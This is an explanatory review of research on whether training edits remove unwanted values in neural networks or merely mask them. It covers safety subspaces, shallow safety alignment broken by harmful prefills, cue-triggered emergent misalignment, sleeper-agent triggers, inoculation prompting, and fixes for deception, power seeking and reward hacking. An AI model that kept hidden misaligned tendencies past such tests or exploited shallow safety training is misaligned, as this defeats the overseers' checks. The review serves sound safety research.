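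They subtracted each original model's weights from those of its safety-trained version. They then used a standard decomposition to rank the directions of that change by how much of it each accounted for, and took the top k as a candidate safety subspace. Next they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and projected each new weight change onto the candidate subspace or onto everything outside it. As controls, they repeated the projections with randomly chosen directions from the same decomposition and with directions from a random matrix.

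The candidate safety subspace contained about the same share of the harmful change as of the maths change, and no more than random subspaces did. A true safety subspace should have contained more of the harmful change. The top directions were special only in that changes along them had larger effects. When the researchers kept only the part of a change that lay along these directions, the maths change improved maths more, and the harmful change did more harm, than when they kept an equally large random part.

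The test closest to a removal used a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. The researchers tried to remove the harm from the resulting change and keep the maths gain. In the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the full change raised accuracy on a maths test from 61% to 73%. It also raised harmfulness, which another language model scored from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. One partial version of the change kept about 58% of the maths gain and 56% of the added harm, and a smaller one kept 33% of the gain and 42% of the harm. Across the models, cutting the top safety directions reduced maths performance more sharply than cutting random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

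Ponkshe and colleagues then looked elsewhere for a safety subspace. They measured the overlap between two subspaces by adding up the squared cosines between their directions and dividing by the number of directions in the smaller one, which gives 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. For the models' standard alignment training, the largest overlap was between the weight changes from maths training and harmful training. For models tuned only on safe answers, it was between the changes from maths training and safety training. The changes from harmful training and safety training overlapped less in both cases, although they might be expected to share the most directions because they push behaviour in opposite ways. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts also did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from harmless maths prompts. The weight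 results held for single layers and for a different method of safety training.

These experiments cover only linear subspaces, mostly the dominant ones. A distinction that accounts for little of the total change could lie outside the top directions and still matter. For example, a targeted comparison of prompts can find the refusal direction, which has a large effect on behaviour. The harmful behaviour had also just been learned through fine-tuning, and had not guided an agent through a long reward-training run. The study is good evidence against filtering weight changes through the main directions of safety training, but much weaker evidence on whether some other edit could separate an agent's goals from its skills.

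Some findings suggest that safety behaviour depends on a more localised part of the network. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier work in which deleting a carefully chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left its capabilities intact. The paper's own theory is that the alignment of each skill lies in a small subspace where performance is unusually sensitive to change. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' result, because a behaviour can depend heavily on a few weights that other behaviours also use.

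Developers can also sometimes remove part of an edit's side effects while keeping its intended effect. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and it sometimes makes the model easier to attack. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a test in which a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, raised the success rate of attacks by 10.6 points. The researchers had already found the harmful component of three other vectors. Removing the average of those components from the sycophancy vector cut the increase to 4.7 points and preserved the intended effect. Removing a component fitted to the sycophancy vector itself brought the success rate below its original level.

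### Low-damage fixes found by search

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, is the broadest evidence that developers can change unwanted behaviour with only moderate side effects. The study had AI agents try to fix ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the scores and tried again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

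Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.50 to 0.91 would have closed 82% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Shares of 90%, 90% and 0% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to improve the score on every benchmark.

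The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, defined as false statements the model makes under pressure despite having the correct information. They closed 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. The other seven results ranged from 39% for concealing uncertainty to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance because each is the best of 44 to 221 noisy attempts.

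The improvements carried over to new tests. Each failure had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The unseen benchmark for power seeking was a set of text adventure games. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the improvised conversations with an AI auditor, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

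A capability filter rejected methods that did too much damage. It used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient. Chen and colleagues calculate that a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

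Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed level or rose for eight of the ten failures, and maths scores did so for seven, although maths fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking fix. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. Each drop was within the margin of error, but if the fixes had no real effect, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The true probability is somewhat higher because the ten comparisons used only five models and so shared baselines, but chance is still a poor explanation. The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described general capability as preserved, whereas the current abstract says it was "largely" preserved.

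In several of these failures, the model complies too readily with an attacker, a planted instruction or a request for private information. Training it to comply less may also weaken its ordinary ability to follow instructions, which could explain the pattern of losses. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but entanglement would produce this kind of damage.

Low-damage fixes may exist for many behaviours but be hard to find at the first attempt. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. They covered seven of the failures, and on three of those no idea both passed the filter and improved every benchmark.

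This result is compatible with the safety-subspace study. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered a finished weight change through fixed directions, while the agents in the Anthropic study could use almost any training method and change the weights in any way. The result also doesn't show that the fixes removed anything, because Chen and colleagues measured behaviour and did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reward training on other tasks.

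### Narrow edits to a single ability

Other researchers have tried to make the edit itself as small as possible. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, removed single abilities from language models by adding a small correction to their weight matrices. Each correction had rank 2, which means that it could change a matrix's output along only two directions. The researchers trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, using the loss

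log p(correct) − log p(incorrect),

to bring the two probabilities closer together until the model could no longer tell the answers apart. To protect everything else, they penalised any effect of the correction on ordinary text. Two further penalties kept the correction small and concentrated it in few weights.

They compared this method with eight others that find the parts of a network most involved in a task and then add noise to them. One task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, such as completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The results below are for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The last column shows average accuracy on 24 other tasks.

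| Edit | Drop in accuracy on the target task | Perplexity | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| SCALPEL | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Noise in parts found by causal tracing | 0.38 | 104 | 0.04 |
| Noise in parts found by attribution patching | 0.30 | 19.7 | 0.25 |

Causal tracing finds important parts of a network by restoring their normal activations after the network has been disrupted, and attribution patching estimates much the same thing with less computation. Adding noise to the parts that causal tracing identified weakened the target ability almost as much as SCALPEL did, but it also severely damaged the model's other abilities. The collateral damage therefore depended heavily on the edit, not only on the ability being removed. A part of a network that is essential to one task can also be used for others.

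SCALPEL removed abilities only partially. On the other four tasks (translation, common sense, moral reasoning and analogies), accuracy fell by 0.20 to 0.28, while average accuracy elsewhere stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. When Fu and colleagues removed common sense from six models, the drop ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. They reported no test of whether the abilities return with further training. They also targeted abilities, not values. Losing the ability to recognise the right answer to a moral question does not rid a model of an unwanted aim, and may remove something that would help keep such an aim in check. Still, the experiments show that a narrow, carefully trained edit can leave average performance almost unchanged.

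### An edit that hid the cheese

An early attempt to weaken a goal directly shows why an average like this is not enough. In 2023, Mini and colleagues tried to weaken their maze agent's tendency to go towards the cheese. This tendency competed with another, to go towards the top right corner, where the cheese had been during training. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Then they subtracted this vector from the activations at every step.

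Researchers tested the edit in 100 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. It could still move through the maze, and it often headed for the corner as if the cheese weren't there. The edit needed no training or change to the weights. Judged only by cheese-seeking and navigation, it worked very well.

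After a closer look, Mini and colleagues concluded instead that subtracting the vector probably removed the agent's ability to see cheese at a particular location. In many mazes, the edited agent behaved just like an unedited agent in the same maze with no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not increase cheese-seeking, which would be surprising if the vector measured how much the agent wanted cheese. This explanation is incomplete, however, because in a few mazes the edited agent behaved differently from an unedited agent in the same maze with no cheese.

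The edit had weakened a goal largely by damaging a capability, and no task in the maze could reveal that damage. An agent that had to avoid the cheese, or report the cheese's location, would have failed immediately. In the keys agent, the same edit would stop both the hoarding and the useful fetching.

### Choosing what to test

The best skills to test for damage are those the agent used to pursue the old value. For the keys agent, these are detecting keys, reaching them and judging how many it needs. Developers could put the agent in mazes with three keys and ten chests and measure how quickly it fetches each key. They could also compare its performance in situations that need the same skill but differ in whether the old value would apply. If the agent still walks efficiently to a chest but not to a useful key, the edit has probably damaged how it handles keys rather than its general ability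 to navigate.

For language models, the neighbouring skills are harder to list. After an edit to reduce flattery, developers might test tact, encouragement and the ability to predict what a user believes. An edit to reduce deception should leave a model able to write fiction, play a bluffing game and recognise a lie. Developers can find further skills to test by measuring how much each skill's signal overlaps with the removed direction. A skill at 30° to that direction deserves more attention than one at 80°. They should also test the edited model in several languages, because an edit can damage its Vietnamese without affecting its English.

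Tests should check for damage to other values as well as to skills. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can worsen another. They had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested. The best remaining method closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% that the released model closed.

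Broad benchmarks can detect general damage, but their scoring can hide a loss. In the Anthropic study, the MMLU score depended only on which of four letters the model rated most likely, so a model could lose the ability to write a coherent paragraph and still pass. The score before the edit must also be high enough for a drop to show. Chen and colleagues let models write out their working in maths because small models that had to answer immediately did so badly that the filter could not have detected a real decline.

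An average can hide a large loss on a single task. If mean accuracy across 24 tasks falls from 0.50 to 0.49, every task may have dropped by 0.01, or one may have dropped by 0.24. That one task might test the skill most closely tied to the removed value. It is safer to report each task separately and give the largest drop as much attention as the mean.

### Deciding how much loss to accept

Small tests cannot rule out moderate damage. With 200 prompts and a pass rate near 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either side of the score. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by almost 13 points. A direct test of the difference would detect a drop of about 9 points, so it might have flagged some of the instruction-following losses that passed the filter. Detecting a drop of 2 points would take about 4,000 prompts for each model. Comparing the two models'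 answers prompt by prompt would take fewer, because both models would get the same result on many prompts.

Developers also have to decide how much evidence an edit needs to pass. The filter in the Anthropic study passed a method unless the damage was clear. A stricter rule would set a maximum loss in advance and pass an edit only if the data ruled out anything larger. Suppose the limit is 5 points, similar to the 5% that Deeb and Roger allowed in their unlearning tests. An edit that showed no drop on 200 prompts would still fail, because the data would be compatible with a loss of up to 9 points. The right limit depends on the skill. It may be acceptable for a medical assistant to get slightly worse at writing verse, but not at reading dosages.

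Comparing the edited network with the original can overstate the damage. A network that used to exploit faulty tests in programming tasks may score lower once it stops, even if it is no worse at programming. If developers have a network that never acquired the value, they can use it as the comparison to see how much of the drop is real damage. Otherwise, they can remove the faulty tests from the benchmark and compare the edited and original networks again.

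They should also measure damage at the full strength of the edit they plan to use. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* presents a theory in which the loss from moving the weights within a sensitive subspace grows at least in proportion to the square of the distance. Doubling an edit could then quadruple the damage, so testing a weaker version may make the edit look safer than it is.

A random edit of the same size is a useful control, as it was for Ponkshe and colleagues. If it harms the agent's key-fetching as much as the real edit does, the edit is probably just too large, and a smaller one may work. If only the real edit harms key-fetching, the value and the skill probably depend on some of the same parts of the network. Developers then need to try a different layer, a different direction or more training on the skill they want to keep.

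## Testing whether only the outputs changed

An edit can stop the keys agent from hoarding and leave all its skills intact without removing the value. The agent may be almost unchanged internally, with one connection weakened. Even a network with only two weights can end up in this state after ordinary training.

### Hiding in two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a second weight w₂, so that

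output = w₂·w₁·x.

In the keys agent, w₁ might stand for how strongly the network registers a spare key, and w₂ for how strongly that signal moves the agent towards it. Set x to 1 and call the output f. Training the output towards a target y means lowering the loss ½(f − y)². In gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = (y − f)·w₂ and dw₂/dt = (y − f)·w₁.

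The square of w₁ therefore changes at the rate 2w₁·dw₁/dt = 2(y − f)·w₁w₂. The square of w₂ changes at the same rate, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar quantity stays constant between neighbouring layers in a network of any depth if the layers only multiply and add.

Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, so the output is 3 and w₁² − w₂², which stays constant during training, is 9 − 1 = 8. Developers then train the output down to zero, which requires one of the weights to reach zero. It can't be w₁, because w₁² − w₂² would then be zero or negative, so w₂ falls to 0 and w₁ ends at √8, or about 2.83. The upstream weight, w₁, keeps 94% of its original size, yet the output is zero for every input, just as it would be if both weights were zero.

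The surviving weight matters if training resumes. The output changes at the rate

df/dt = w₁·dw₂/dt + w₂·dw₁/dt = (y − f)(w₁² + w₂²).

If the target goes back to 3, the edited network starts at a rate of 3 × 8 = 24. A new network with both weights at 0.1 has an output of 0.01 and starts at 2.99 × 0.02, or about 0.06, so the edited network starts about 400 times faster. Its advantage shrinks later because the new network speeds up as its weights grow. Solving the equation shows that the edited network reaches 90% of the target in 0.26 units of time, while the new one takes 1.32, about five times as long.

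The outcome also depends on the starting weights. From w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the same training would remove the upstream weight and keep the downstream one. If both weights started at √3, both would shrink towards zero. All three networks start with an output of 3 and end with an output close to 0, so their outputs don't show which weights remain.

### What a real network adds

Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls every weight steadily towards zero. Das and colleagues show that it shrinks the difference w₁² − w₂² by a factor of e^(−2λt), where λ is its strength. With λ = 0.01, the surviving weight in the example would take about 69 units of time to halve, while the output loses 99% of its size in just over half a unit, so developers who stop when the behaviour disappears would stop far too early.

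Real training also takes steps of finite size, which let the difference drift. The drift is proportional to the square of the step size in plain gradient descent, and to the step size in adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately. But both kinds of drift depend on the gradient and can stop once the output is right. In one two-weight example, Das and colleagues found that Adam moved the difference from −35 to only about −27 before the gradient vanished. When they added the noise that comes from training on small batches of examples, the difference went to about 0.

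The training method also made a large difference in real image classifiers. With plain gradient descent and small steps, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% depending on the scale of the random starting weights, although every network fit its training images almost perfectly. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 barely changed the gap. A standard recipe with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images eliminated the gap. These networks retained traces of their random starting weights, not of a learned value, so the results apply only loosely to removing a value. Still, they suggest that the number of training examples or passes is a poor guide to how much of an old value remains.

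In a real network, the upstream weights may also support useful skills, as the key detector does. An agent that never learned to hoard also has a strong key detector. A surviving detector is therefore evidence of masking only if it differs from that agent's, for example by responding more strongly to unneeded keys.

Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, so a signal can also be hidden by staying below it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks, describes cases where a suppressed signal stayed below the threshold but still distinguished one input from another. Restoring the unit's bias, a single number, to its value from before the suppression partly exposed the signal again. In other networks the study describes, restoring the bias had no effect because the earlier layers had been free to change.

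### Neurons that learn to suppress

A network can also bring an output to zero by leaving the original contribution alone and adding an opposite one. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this in language models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They estimated how much each neuron, meaning a single number among the activations, contributed to the old answer:

A = h × ∂P/∂h,

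where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. If h is 2 and P rises by 0.1 for each unit of h, the neuron contributes about +0.2. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a slope of −0.07 contributes −0.21 and roughly cancels it.

The researchers calculated these contributions before and after unlearning. Erasing a fact should reduce the positive contributions, while hiding it should increase the negative ones. For most of the methods they tested, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and negative preference optimisation, the negative contributions grew more than the positive ones fell. These methods had trained neurons to suppress the answer while leaving much of what produced it in place.

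Yang and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged negative contributions from growing during unlearning, and the positive contributions now fell in every layer. This suggests that suppression results partly from how developers train the network, and that a different loss can shift training towards erasure. However, the measure is a local estimate of influence, and it shrinks for every neuron when P gets close to zero. A small positive contribution after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the source is gone.

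Earlier work had already reduced toxic language in GPT-2 with little change to the weights behind it. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that every set of weights, including those that promoted toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original after training. The paper attributes the cleaner output to many small changes acting together. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) re-examined the more specific explanation that DPO works by dampening a few toxic neurons, and found it incomplete. The near-identical weights are also limited evidence that only the outputs changed, because a short fine-tuning run may barely move any weights, whether or not it removes something.

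*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) ran the same inputs through a model before and after unlearning and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. Using these averages to counteract the edit recovered some of the lost knowledge, much more than control vectors did. Like the results from Yang and colleagues, this finding concerns facts. No comparable study has measured the effect of suppressing neurons associated with an aim such as hoarding keys.

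### Changes confined to the first few words

Masking can also affect only part of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, changed mainly the first few tokens of a response. They called this shallow safety alignment.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If P and Q are the probabilities from two models, the divergence is

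D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v)·log(P(v)/Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v. It is zero when the models agree exactly. As a simplified example, suppose an answer can start in only two ways. If a safety-trained model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and the original does so 30% of the time, the divergence is about 1.14. If the probabilities at a later point are 60% and 55%, it is only about 0.005.

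Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by another model. They fed this text to the safety-trained and original versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and measured how much the two versions' predictions diverged at each token. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model's predictions were close to the original's. When the researchers started the answer with longer stretches of harmful text, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

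The researchers also tested the reverse, using the original Llama model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they made its answers begin with a short apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%, so the opening alone was almost enough to make the model look safe.

This makes shallow training an easy solution to learn. Example refusals rarely begin with half a harmful answer and then change course. In reward training, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward cannot correct what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training adjusts the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.05, the adjustment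 is proportional to 0.95. If a later token already has a probability of 0.98, because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, the adjustment is proportional to only 0.02. The paper's theorem assumes that later probabilities approach 1, but in its measurements they levelled off lower, so the real effect is weaker than the theorem predicts.

Newer training methods change more of the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training a model to reason about safety produced high divergence throughout the response on safety questions and low divergence on general questions. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then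 reply. Training changed the whole assessment phase and had its largest effect near the decision, after which the trained and untrained models gradually converged.

Shallowness therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model. One version of Ma and colleagues' method raised a Llama model's share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% across five tests with multi-turn conversations, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refused on one test from 10.0% to 20.4%. Changing more of the reply still doesn't amount to removing the tendency. The method leaves a written decision in control of the reply, and when the researchers overwrote that decision, the reply's safety changed accordingly. KL divergence compares only outputs, so it can reveal a change confined to a few tokens but can't establish that a deeper change removed the underlying tendency.

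### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to test for masking across contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways to prevent or correct this misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the instructions that accompany the bad examples. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had other language models judge the answers. Then they repeated the questions with features of the bad training data added. In many of these experiments, models that had seemed safe gave harmful or deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to their training.

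In the first experiment on mixing, the researchers built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

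The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the user's question, that asked for the answer in a code template. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the cue and 22.3% with it. Even with 90% insecure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers without the cue, and the rate with the cue rose only slightly, to 25.0%. These rates are averages, and results varied widely between questions. On some questions, adding more insecure code made misaligned answers less common.

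| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
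| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Training a model on benign data after it has acquired an unwanted disposition resembles an attempt to repair it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign conversations. After 10,000, the model still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with the code cue as without it. The cued rate was only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400, and most of those answers came from two of the eight questions. The researchers found the same pattern with another benign dataset and another model. These results are evidence that the behaviour still depended on context, but also that a lot of later training can make it rare even when cued.

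A simple model can reproduce both patterns. In this model, the probability of a misaligned answer is σ(u + v·c), where c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise. If all the bad examples contain the cue and none of the good ones do, training can fit both by making u low and v high. For example, u = −5 and v = 4 give a misaligned answer 0.7% of the time without the cue and 27% with it. Later training on benign examples without the cue doesn't change v, which is multiplied by zero, but it can still lower u. Reducing u to −8 lowers the rates to 0.03% and 1.8%, even though the cue's influence, v, is the same as before.

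This fits the explanation that Dubiński and colleagues propose, in which fine-tuning creates one tendency that applies everywhere and another that depends on context. Their interventions reduce the general tendency without fully erasing the context-dependent one. They stress that the interventions can still be worthwhile, because they often eliminate misalignment when cues are absent and lower its rate when cues are present. However, a clean result on a standard test does not prove that the problem has gone. They also point to earlier "sleeper agent" experiments, in which behaviour that researchers had deliberately tied to a trigger survived several kinds of safety training.

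The keys agent could learn a similar dependence. Suppose its original mazes had grey walls, and its developers corrected it using key-rich mazes that all had blue walls. The agent could learn to stop hoarding only when the walls were blue. Tests in blue-walled mazes would then show no hoarding, no matter how many mazes were used.

### Inoculation prompting

In the third intervention, inoculation prompting, developers train the model with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The instruction is meant to account for the behaviour in the training examples, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general tendency.

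Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. Adding this instruction in training reduces misalignment on standard questions, but the trained models still gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so under the same prompts.

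Another experiment produced a larger effect. Its training data combined 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same distinctive format as those 90. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role-play, seven of the ten models did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers restored that prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back, at rates that varied widely between models. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the behaviour returned only under very similar wording.

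The source of the training examples matters too. Researchers trained some GPT-4.1 models on deliberately wrong answers written by GPT-4.1 and others on answers written by another model. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the first group gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time and the second group 21.6%. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect on the first group. In a similar test, using a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning also helped, reducing DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

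These differences may explain why inoculation has looked better in practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reward training, where a model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues used small supervised runs and did not test full reward training. But the dependence on cues also appears when inoculation is used before late fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) did this with an invented word in the instructions, and every related prompt it tested raised misalignment. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent this.

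### Building a matched test

A test for masking should change the context and keep everything else the same. Developers can first list what the training examples had in common, both those that created the value and those meant to remove it. For the keys agent, the list might include wall colour, maze size and the number of chests. Developers can then take one maze and change one of these features at a time, keeping the keys and chests in the same positions. For a language model, they can ask the same question with and without the training data's format, subject or instructions.

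Researchers should run the same tests on a reference network that never acquired the value, because some cues change any network's behaviour. If a cue raises misaligned answers from 1% to 20% in the edited model and from 0% to 15% in the reference, only 4 points of the edited model's 19-point increase are evidence of something the edit left behind. A cue that explicitly asks for bad behaviour can mislead in this way, so the harmless prompts that affected only the inoculated models are more informative.

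The number of answers limits how low a rate a test can rule out. If a behaviour never appears in n independent answers, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. With 100 answers to each of eight questions, that limit is just under 0.4%, barely low enough to exclude the rate that remained after 10,000 benign examples. For any single question, the limit is 3%.

Finding the right cues is harder than counting the answers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared two ways of predicting which system prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. One was similarity in meaning between each prompt and the original inoculation prompt. The other was similarity inside the network. For each prompt t, they calculated

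average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h(q, t) is the activation just before the model begins its answer and μ is the average activation on the inoculated training examples.

The internal measure worked better. For emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, its rank correlation with the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity in meaning. In a second task, where the researchers had used inoculation to stop a model from answering in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Results for a model twice the size were similar. Developers could use the internal measure to decide which prompts to test first, but they would need to know the original training context. Kwon and colleagues also note that a correlation doesn't establish that the similar activations cause the behaviour.

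The test should also cover everything the system does. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on conversations removed misalignment from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six parts of an agent's record, including its reasoning, tool use and final answer. In one case, a method removed a secret from the final answer, but the secret still appeared in a tool's results. They also point out that some unlearning tests count a refusal to answer as forgetting. Such a test could miss an agent that declines to discuss keys but still collects them.

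### Looking inside the network

Internal probes can help when the outputs show no sign of the old value, but they have to detect the value itself rather than a skill the agent used to pursue it, such as locating keys. Developers could again use moments when the edited agent already has enough keys. If its activations still predict which spare key the old agent would have fetched, and a reference agent's activations don't, part of the old preference has probably survived.

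Developers can also undo part of the edit and see what returns. In the two-weight example, restoring w₂ to 1 would immediately raise the output from 0 to 2.83. The same change in a new network with weights of 0.1 would give an output of only 0.1. Restoring only the signal between the two weights would leave the output at 0, because w₂ is still zero. Developers therefore need to test both the parts that produce a signal and the parts that respond to it.

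*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes a test of the second kind for 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers. The test restores the internal features associated with a forgotten type of image and checks whether the later layers recognise that type again. The researchers first confirmed that the features were specific. Removing them cut accuracy on the relevant images by more than 80% and changed accuracy on other images by no more than 1%. Without this check, restoring a feature might give the network information it no longer produces itself.

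*Hidden not Deleted* recommends three precautions that would also apply to the keys agent:

- Repeat the restoration on inputs without the target. If the agent starts heading for keys in a maze that has none, the intervention has created a behaviour instead of revealing one.
- Measure whether the signal still distinguishes between cases, as well as how large it is. An agent may fetch a spare key only 1% of the time and still consistently favour the keys it used to hoard.
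- Record which layers the edit could change. A restoration that works when only the last layer was trainable may fail when the earlier ones could adapt, even if information about the target survives.

### What the results can support

If a cue brings the behaviour back in the edited network but has little effect on the reference, the edit masked the value in at least some contexts. The behaviour may return only rarely, and the edit may still have made the system safer. Developers also learn of a specific gap to work on, such as a wall colour or question format missing from the corrective training.

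Clean outputs combined with unusual internal signals are harder to interpret, because the signals may be remnants that no longer affect any decision, or they may belong to a skill that the reference network learned differently. Changing the signals and watching the agent's choices can give stronger evidence than reading them with a probe. If moderate changes along the suspected direction bring back hoarding in the edited agent but not in the reference agent, the remnant probably still matters.

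Clean results on every test don't establish that the value was removed, because they cover only the contexts tested and the rates the sample could detect. Without the original training data, developers are unlikely to guess the relevant cue, which can be as ordinary as the fishing-trip question. The two-weight network shows a more basic limit of output tests. After the edit, it outputs zero for every possible input, so no question could reveal the surviving weight. Only examining the weights or running a retraining test could distinguish it from a network that never learned.

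## Testing whether the value comes back

A value can return after an edit in two ways. Traces of it may survive in the weights, where later training reactivates them. Or the edit may have removed it completely, but the environment still rewards it, so the network learns it again. Suppose the edited keys agent is trained again in its original mazes, where chests outnumber keys, and later hoards keys again when they are plentiful. If the hoarding returned after a few thousand training steps, when a new agent would need millions to learn it, surviving traces are the likely cause. If it took as long as it would in a new agent, the agent probably learned it again from the mazes, and a more thorough edit would not have helped.

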